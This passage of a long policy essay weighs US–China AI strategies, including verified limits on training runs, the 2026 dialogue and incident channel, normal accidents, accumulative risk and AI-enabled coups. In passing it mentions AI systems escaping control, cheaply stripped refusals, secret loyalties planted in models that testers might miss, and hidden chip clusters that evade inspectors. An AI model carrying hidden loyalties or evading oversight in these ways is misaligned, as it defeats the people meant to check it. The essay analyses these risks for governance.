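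The promise can help without being completely convincing. An adversary would fear for its survival only if it believed that AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would then trample others. Suppose that Chinese leaders put these at 70%, 80% and 60%. The chance of being trampled is then 34%, just above the 30% at which preventive war began to make sense in the earlier example. Cutting the last estimate to 50% lowers the total to 28%, which makes waiting the better choice. Reassurance would also reduce enmity in the race model, and so weaken the pressure to skimp on safety.

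If adversaries are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, they become much harder to reassure. Patell and Guest identify two reasons. The first is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial to one that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. They call this the power shift problem, a form of the commitment problem behind preventive war. The second is that a country's intentions can change, because elections replace its leaders and power may corrupt those who stay. Even if one president's promise is sincere, it is weak evidence of what the next will do. Whether democracies keep their commitments better than other states is a separate dispute.

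Political scientists usually look for credibility in costly signals, which are sacrifices that a dishonest state would not make. Many of these fail here. Suppose that a preventive attack would do the United States 20 units of harm, and that dominating the world would be worth 50 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 units to prevent the attack. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 70, because preventing the attack would also protect its chance of dominating. The aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that the restrained one would.

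A penalty that applies only if a promise is broken works better. If the United States placed assets worth 60 with a third party and lost them only if it dominated others, an aggressive government would lose a net 10 by going ahead, while a restrained one would lose nothing. Patell and Guest consider such an escrow one of the more promising signals, but admit that it has almost no precedent. The deposit would have to exceed the gains from domination, which could be enormous, and the third party would have to keep it out of reach of the most powerful country in history.

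A government would reassure its rivals most completely by making itself unable to trample them. For example, developers could build AI systems that refuse to help design weapons capable of disarming another country, even when their own government asks. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. Every successor that an AI helps to build would also have to refuse, and ordinary science done with AI could still lead to such weapons. Preventing anyone from reprogramming the systems to remove the refusal would create a new danger, since correcting an AI's goals may be the only way to stop an accident.

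For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend combining weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Diplomats could repeat American assurances regularly, which would help with the problem of changing intentions. They could also find out whether anyone believed the assurances. Mazarr adds the opposite of MAIM, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

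Companies matter too. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An executive who talks about using AI for permanent Western supremacy may therefore undo some of what a diplomat achieves, whatever the government's real plans.

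### Riding out the transition

A government can reduce its rival's incentive to attack without persuading the rival of anything. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their aim is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, however long that takes, and to keep as many choices as possible open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

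Rideout draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, including secure second-strike forces. It should similarly weaken two temptations to attack. A rival would gain little by attacking data centres that will soon be working again, and the United States would have less reason to attack a rival that is ahead in AI, because it would expect to survive the rival's lead.

Dispersal protects computing capacity less well than it protects a nuclear deterrent. One surviving submarine can still destroy several cities, but if one data centre in ten survives, training continues at roughly a tenth of the speed. Dispersing data centres is therefore better at keeping an AI programme alive than at preserving its lead over rivals. Stored copies of models, spare chips and independent power supplies may matter more than the number of sites.

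Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines this approach with restraint, better intelligence and continued investment in AI. It extends resilience from data centres to the rest of society through stronger computer security, protected infrastructure and plans for disaster recovery. Mazarr expects the main danger to be a series of separate attacks and accidents, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control. Bombing a rival's data centres would prevent few of these. He also believes Chinese experts do not see a sudden strategic defeat approaching, which would give both countries time to prepare.

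If that is wrong and AI improves very quickly, the preparations will come too late, because new power plants and hardened networks take years to build. But a country can start this work without an agreement, and most of it would also help against ordinary hackers and natural disasters, so this strategy is the easiest of the four to justify.

Rideout is also the least complete strategy. It would make a hostile strike less tempting, but a company could still train a dangerous model in a well-protected data centre. Rideout would not directly stop companies from cutting their safety tests to keep up, and confidence that the country can survive anything might even encourage them to do so. Some of its measures also obstruct the other strategies. MAIM only works if data centres stay vulnerable. Mazarr recommends "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of the AI industry, which would make arms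 inspections harder.

### A verified agreement

In the fourth strategy, governments agree on limits and check one another's compliance. The limit might be a ban on training runs above a certain size, a pause before AI automates its own development, or a minimum set of safety tests. In every case, according to Patell and Guest, each side would have to confirm that the other's known AI systems comply and that the other has no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second is harder to confirm because a hidden system could still exist elsewhere, however many inspections find no violations.

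Governments could begin verification by tracking the specialised chips used to train AI models. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of these chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. Governments could give each chip a number, record it at the factory and follow the chip through every sale. Inspectors would then know roughly how much computing power each country had.

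The register would miss chips sold before it began, chips made in undeclared factories, and smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000.

To estimate how much that matters, suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. Suppose also that each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's 2022 H100 achieves in practice.

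| Hidden chips | Time needed for the banned training run |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About eight years |
| 100,000 | About nine and a half months |
| 1,000,000 | About one month |

All 140,000 smuggled chips could train such a model in seven months if one buyer had them in one place, which is unlikely. A small leak is therefore tolerable at first, but becomes less so as researchers learn to train equally good models with less computation. If the computation required halved every year, then after three years 10,000 hidden chips could train an equally good model in one year. Any limit would therefore have to fall over time, and the register would have to become more accurate as it did.

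The next step is to find and enter the data centres. A cluster of 100,000 such chips uses about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can often see. Inspectors could compare electricity records with the declared sites, visit those sites, and count the chips. They would be much less likely to notice a cluster of 10,000 chips, which uses about 15 megawatts and fits in an ordinary commercial building.

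Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for, since the same chips can be used to forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or train a banned model. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to check that the results matched the saved snapshots. Inspectors could examine a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1% of its registered chips for a secret project, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

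Even a perfect training record would show only how much computation went into a model, not everything the model can do. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and most of that computation resembles ordinary use. Anyone who holds a finished model can also change it. Patell and Guest note that removing a model's trained refusals costs little, so inspectors could not be sure that a model they had approved would still behave the same way later. Chips that enforce limits themselves might close some of these gaps, but their designers think the technology could take several years to develop.

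Inspections also reveal secrets, because an inspector who can confirm how a company trained its model may learn how to build a better one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied this problem for other technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They found that arms control is most difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, so inspections must be intrusive, and when the technology is used throughout the economy and armed forces, so intrusive inspections expose too much. AI has both features. To protect secrets, inspectors could work with sealed equipment in a neutral building, and developers could prove some facts about their models without showing them, but no two rivals have tried this at scale.

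The biggest difficulty may be what happens after a violation. Verification can show that a rival is keeping an agreement now, but it cannot ensure that the rival will keep it next year, and a country that withdraws would still own its data centres. The agreement's value depends on how long that country would then need to gain a dangerous lead, and on whether the others could catch up in that time. Imperfect checks could still be worthwhile if they gave a year's warning, though a month's warning might be nearly useless if AI were already improving itself quickly.

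### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have not attempted anything this ambitious. Trade negotiators handled the AI dialogue and incident channel that the governments agreed on during Xi's September visit. Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that officials had discussed AI during economic talks just before the visit, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those talks to press for the channel.

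The American and Chinese published accounts of the summit are almost identical apart from some of the words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the official Chinese list of results from Xinhua calls it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts, explains that the American term means AI. If so, the difference is only in the name, but it could still cause trouble if someone later argued that a dangerous but fairly ordinary AI system was not "super intelligence"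 and did not need to be reported.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. China's account is more general. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always stays under human control.

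| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Human control, as described after Shenzhen | Humans take part in any military decision, and AI may not launch major military actions by itself | AI must always remain under human control |
| Wider cooperation | Trump opposes global regulation | Xi calls for joint work on risks |

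BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but not what the guardrails are. It adds that Trump spoke of a strong shared interest in superintelligence without defining it. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the guardrails are best regarded as an intention.

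The military pledge is more specific but still very loose. Bessent's wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which differ greatly because armed forces make thousands of minor decisions a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Even an officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI system's list of targets is involved in the decision. Neither country could easily check the other's command software, which is among a state's best-kept secrets.

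In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen pledge extended that principle to conventional forces, where AI is already in use and the temptation to automate is much greater. Even a pledge that nobody can verify may influence what generals ask engineers to build and help an officer or official who wants to object to a fully automated system.

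### Whether an incident channel would help

Journalists have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It let leaders send private messages quickly, and they used it during the Middle East war of 1967 to explain naval movements that might have looked threatening.

An AI channel could do something similar. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Bessent's explanation that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious AI incidents. If a swarm of AI agents belonging to an American company broke into Chinese power networks without orders from anyone, China might assume it was an attack. Through the channel, the US could quickly tell China that it was an accident and help Chinese engineers stop it.

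The message would be more useful if China had a reason to believe it, because a deliberate attacker would say the same thing. To provide one, the United States might have to hand over records of what the agents did, or shut down the company's systems while China watched. Governments would benefit from settling these details before a crisis. Yet Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count and what notice each side would give. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

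A channel also helps only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. Chinese officials have often treated military contact as a reward for good relations, whereas American officials see it as a safeguard when relations are bad. The planned memorandum on crisis communication would be a better test of whether this is changing. One model for it is the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set out the manoeuvres ships should avoid and the signals they should use. The two navies reviewed it every year, even when relations were terrible.

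CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports analysts' view that the September summit brought no major breakthrough but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. That seems about right. An earlier official dialogue on AI met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet again under Biden, so even regular meetings would be progress.

### Chip controls and Trump's rejection of global rules

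On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new restrictions cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 would remain the best chip China could buy under licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, while the disputes over chips and export controls stayed unresolved.

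Bessent argued that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and rivals can compete and cooperate at once. The American and Soviet governments limited their missiles in the 1970s while improving them as fast as they could. But the controls do affect a future agreement. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to their efforts to build their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind. If they catch up, a growing share of the world's AI chips will come from factories that Western governments can't observe or influence, and a register of chips will depend entirely on China's cooperation. The restrictions on rented computing could help an agreement, because they oblige data-centre owners to find out who their customers are, which inspectors would also need to know.

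In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned of harm to innovation. Xi gave up little by appealing for cooperation, though his appeal sounds more responsible. China is behind, so a common limit would hold back the United States more, and Xi did not offer inspections of Chinese laboratories. Trump's position leaves room for deals between two governments but rules out agreements that would bind other countries. Such agreements matter more as AI chips and expertise spread.

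Taiwan remains the issue most likely to undo these efforts. In the same meeting, Xi told Trump that the United States must handle it correctly to avoid serious upheaval in relations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

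### The end of New START

These modest steps come at a bad time for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the inspections never resumed.

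Other arms control agreements had already broken down. The United States left a treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles in 2019, after years of accusing Russia of breaking it. Both countries then left the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory. China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces, which it is expanding.

New START's checks mostly worked, but Russia stopped the inspections because of the war in Ukraine, and nobody had found a way to protect the treaty from wider disputes. The INF Treaty failed for a different reason. American intelligence discovered a banned Russian missile, Russia denied it, and the United States found no better response than to withdraw. An AI agreement would face both problems, with a technology that is harder to count than missiles and changes much faster.

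The history is partly encouraging. In 1987, after a period of extreme hostility, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, under inspections that would have seemed absurd to both governments ten years earlier. Political relations can improve faster than engineers can invent ways to verify an agreement, which is a good reason to develop those methods before governments are ready to use them.

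### International declarations

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, led by France. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

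On the 23rd, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, lists its aims as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain hopes to negotiate the compact while it chairs the G20 in 2027. Guterres can only appeal to governments, but Burnham could at least negotiate with both the United States and China, since they are G20 members.

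Agreements without the great powers sometimes work. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines greatly reduced their production and use, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Each country that gave up its mines spared some people from injury, whatever the others did. Limits on the most capable AI are different, because a catastrophe could come from a single country that did not join. The Paris Call may achieve more through its corporate signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. If these companies keep their promise to share alerts even when an incident is embarrassing, they could give governments information that the US–China channel would otherwise lack.

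## How weak institutions raise the risk, and how AI weakens them

An alert about a dangerous AI system helps only if the government that receives it can act. To act, the government must detect the danger, judge how serious it is, decide what to do, enforce the decision and correct mistakes. A government that is weak at any of these can let a manageable problem grow into a catastrophe that nobody intended.

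### Five steps in a government's response

Governments rely largely on companies to tell them about dangers in AI. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers to report their largest training runs and share safety test results. The researcher Tom Davidson explains why detection could get harder in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview by Gultasli. Outsiders can watch a company build a data centre over months or years, but they would not see it using AI to improve its algorithms on the chips it already has, especially if it kept the resulting models for internal research instead of selling them.

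Officials need their own expertise or reliable advisers to judge a danger. In 2025 Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The department published the report without noticing that it cited nonexistent academic works. A university researcher noticed the false citations, and Deloitte, which had used an OpenAI model, refunded part of its fee. The European Union's problem was delay. Its AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, but the standards bodies did not finish the technical standards for judging compliance on schedule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements by up to 16 months.

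The US Congress, which Davidson calls gridlocked, has struggled to decide anything about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the proposed ban on state AI regulation, but Congress passed no national rules that year. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies therefore faced state laws that the president opposed and Congress had neither endorsed nor replaced.

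Slow decisions are not always bad, because consultation brings out objections. But Davidson expects that technology may eventually advance ten times faster than it has historically. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of it was due to apply in August 2026. At ten times the historical pace, technology would go through about 50 years' worth of change in that time.

The same Act shows how enforcement can lag behind a decision. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later. Many member states also missed the deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce other parts of the law.

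Australia's government failed for years to correct a mistake in its Robodebt scheme, which from 2015 used a crude automated calculation to decide how much money welfare recipients owed the state. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that the method was unlawful. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's higher division, which published its decisions, and kept using the method until late 2019. By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion. The calculation was much simpler than any modern AI system, so the delay had little to do with technical difficulty.

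Invented numbers can illustrate why correction matters. If the first four steps each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole response works 66% of the time. If the government also catches half of its failures and fixes them in time, the figure rises to 83%. If each step works only 80% of the time, the same rate of correction raises the figure from 41% to 70%. A government that is good at admitting mistakes can therefore make up for much weakness elsewhere, but only when there is enough time to fix the mistakes.

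### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains why some mistakes leave almost no time to correct them. Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

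Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the way a system is built, however careful its operators are. Two properties make them likely. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not expect and its operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each failure causes the next too quickly for anyone to stop it.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
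|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most factories | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

A system with both complex interactions and tight coupling is hard to manage, because the first requires people on the spot who can improvise and the second requires strict central control. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

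AI can push other systems towards the dangerous corner of the table. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes AI systems as "hyper-connectors" that join previously separate parts of critical infrastructure. Ten systems have 45 possible pairwise connections and 20 have 190, so the number of ways they can interfere with one another grows much faster than the number of systems. In the study, an expert on food and water security says that farmers who rely too much on any one technology become less resilient, because resilience comes from a variety of crops, techniques and tools.

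In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. Then a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover and regained most of their losses within half an hour. The pause worked because it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another, and this was possible because the safeguard was already in place.

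Commercial aviation is the best counterexample to Perrow's pessimism. It is complex and fairly tightly coupled, yet flying has become far safer since the 1970s. Independent investigators examine every serious crash, pilots can report their own errors without being punished, and regulators can ground aircraft. Accidents may be inevitable in such systems, but how often they happen seems to depend heavily on institutions. AI has no comparable institutions yet, and it may not be possible to learn from AI accidents as aviation did, through thousands of crashes that each killed a limited number of people.

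### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. She describes an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a triggering event causes it to collapse irreversibly. Writers on existential risk from AI have usually imagined one decisive event instead, such as a superintelligence seizing control.

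Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

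The risk depends mainly on whether societies recover between shocks. Suppose that a society's capacity to respond starts at 100, that each shock removes 20 points, and that the society regains 15 before the next one. Its capacity falls below 50 at the eighth shock. If it regained all 20 points each time, it could withstand such shocks indefinitely. If the shocks came twice as often, it might regain only 7.5 points between them, and its capacity would fall below 50 at the fourth shock, in about a quarter of the time. Small changes in how often shocks come, or in how fast institutions repair the damage, can make a large difference.

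Kasirzadeh addresses the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, replying that today's world is much more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic disrupted life worldwide within weeks, but societies also recovered. Scientists developed vaccines within a year, and no major state collapsed.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes the argument easier to test by dividing it into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total damage will be enough for an existential catastrophe. Bales says only that the argument is plausible enough to deserve study.

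The second claim is the most distinctive, and Bales supports it with four ways in which AI could wear down a society's capacity to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality could create unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so lose interest in solving the problem.
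- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

If Bales is right, societies should take longer to recover from each successive shock of similar size. Places where automation has eliminated many jobs should also cope worse with unrelated shocks, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Ecosystems close to a tipping point are known to recover more slowly, and Kasirzadeh wants researchers to monitor societies for such warning signs and simulate how the harms interact. Institutions that handle the second shock better than the first would be evidence against the claim. Bales acknowledges that this can happen, for example if a dramatic AI accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

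The evidence will be hard to interpret, though. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which uses a narrower definition focused on people's repeated interactions with AI, points out that gradual harms are harder to recognise and to attribute to a cause. The third claim is even harder to assess, because nobody can observe how close a society is to permanent collapse.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in reality people would notice, organise and fight back. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who mentions stabilising feedback and temporary recoveries, but the 2040 scenario contains no organised movement that changes its course. The objection is also not entirely reassuring, because Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself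 cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

### How AI weakens surveillance limits, offices and courts

Governments once needed many people to watch their citizens. In the late 1980s East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. AI can analyse camera footage, messages and payments with far fewer people. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 index that found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including facial recognition in 64. These figures are old, and they count democracies that scan passports together with dictatorships that track protesters. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues provide better evidence of harm. They found in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests.

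AI can also overwhelm institutions. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert election staff to finding documents. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) uses this case to argue that officials have always relied on the effort of writing to limit how many letters they receive. An office that can answer 1,000 letters a week and receives 1,100 will have a backlog of more than 5,000 after a year. AI can write the extra 100 letters for almost nothing, and they add to the backlog even if everything in them is true. If the office uses AI to sort the letters, sorting errors affect who gets a hearing. If it adds fees or complicated forms, it shuts out people with less money and time.

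Courts and auditors also have trouble checking decisions that officials hand over to AI. A lawyer can question a human official under oath, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that an AI system's explanation may not describe how it actually reached its answer. The system can also make millions of decisions, far too many to review one by one, and its developer may use trade-secret law to keep investigators out. Better tools for understanding models would help with unreliable explanations, but not with the number of decisions or the secrecy.

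### How persuasive AI is

Experiments have repeatedly found that AI can change political opinions, usually by modest amounts. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, cited by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, its odds of increasing their agreement with its position were over 80% higher than a human debater's. An 80% increase in odds would raise a 50% chance to about 64%.

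A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, published in December 2025, suggests that a model's power to persuade depends more on its training and instructions than on personal information. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and better instructions made it up to 27% more effective, while tailoring its arguments to the person added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. About 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

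Elections seem to be harder to influence. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

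AI can be more persuasive than people who are paid to persuade. In a study that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues date to 2026, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to steer others towards particular answers in a quiz. They succeeded about 60% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now well out of date, succeeded about 68% of the time.

All these experiments supplied people for the AI to talk to, but a real campaign would have to attract them. If it could persuade only one opposing voter in 20 to talk to its chatbot, a shift of 3.9 points among those who did would be an average shift of about 0.2 points across all opposing voters. Rival campaigns would also use their own chatbots. In early 2025, Bales judged that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results so far. The larger danger may come from assistants that people already consult every day,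 because whoever controls them does not need to find an audience. A government or company could give such an assistant a slight political bias that users would struggle to notice.

### Dependence on a few companies

Most governments depend on others for the most capable AI because they cannot build it themselves. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify three points where others can put pressure on them: the supply of chips, access to cloud computing, and access to the models. A government knows when a supplier cuts it off, but it may not notice when a model frames policy questions according to its developer's values or refuses some requests and not others. Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence, but governments still need chips to run them, and many lack staff who could adapt them.

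The dependence can also restrain a government, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. People who fear abuse of state power may welcome the refusal, but Anthropic is unelected, and a company with this power can also use it for bad reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that companies with a temporary lead might also entrench themselves by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in their own favour.

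### Lost bargaining power and gradual disempowerment

Citizens influence their governments partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Suppose human workers produce 60% of a country's output and half of them strike. Output falls by 30%, which few governments could ignore for long. If AI took over enough work that humans produced only 10%, the same strike would reduce output by 5%.

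Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this loss of economic leverage to the politics of oil. States that live on oil revenue instead of broad taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence on oil is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners do little paid work and almost no fighting, yet they have great influence in most democracies because they vote. Losing economic leverage is therefore most dangerous where elections and courts are already weak.

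*Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to the whole of society and calls the process gradual disempowerment. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well because they could not run without human work and thought. As AI replaces people, that dependence disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't, AI produces more of the culture that shapes opinion, and states need their citizens less. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Kulveit et al. think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, even if every AI system does what its designers intend.

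Chin models a version of this process triggered by AI displacing human labour. The hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which is difficult to prevent at the source because people want it. Most of the effort would have to go into managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still afford to live.

The account has a gap, however, because somebody owns the AI systems. If those systems do what their owners want, the profits should go to shareholders, and politicians should win elections by promising to share them. A few people might become enormously powerful, but humanity would not lose control. Defenders of the theory can reply that companies and states already pursue their own survival and growth at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve. Bales adds that AI may pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as economic output, instead of human well-being. These replies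 show how AI could serve people badly, but they don't fully explain why the owners would fail to notice and intervene. An extreme concentration of power among humans therefore seems more likely than the disempowerment of everyone.

### AI-enabled coups

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster way to concentrate power. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and AI could remove that need. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force, and within three hours legislators had got into the building and voted to end martial law. An army of obedient machines might have kept the legislators out.

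The report identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them secret loyalties, which testers might not find and later generations of AI could inherit. And a small group, perhaps inside one company, could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that foreign enemies could also exploit automated forces. Most attacks only destroy weapons, but a successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of them.

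A would-be autocrat may not need a coup. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), democracies now decay more often because elected leaders gradually expand their powers than because of coups, and this route is probably more plausible than an AI-enabled coup. Such a coup would require armed forces that rely on AI for most of their fighting, which is still some way off, and that lack separate AI systems able to resist one another.

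This objection makes a sudden coup seem less likely, but it does less to answer the worry about obedience. Davidson also told Gultasli that officials can question or delay a legally doubtful order, such as one to carry out mass surveillance. An AI system built for complete obedience would do neither, which would help a leader take power slowly as much as overnight. Seizing power this way would also make loss of control more likely, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not let many people check them.

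### How much democracy has declined

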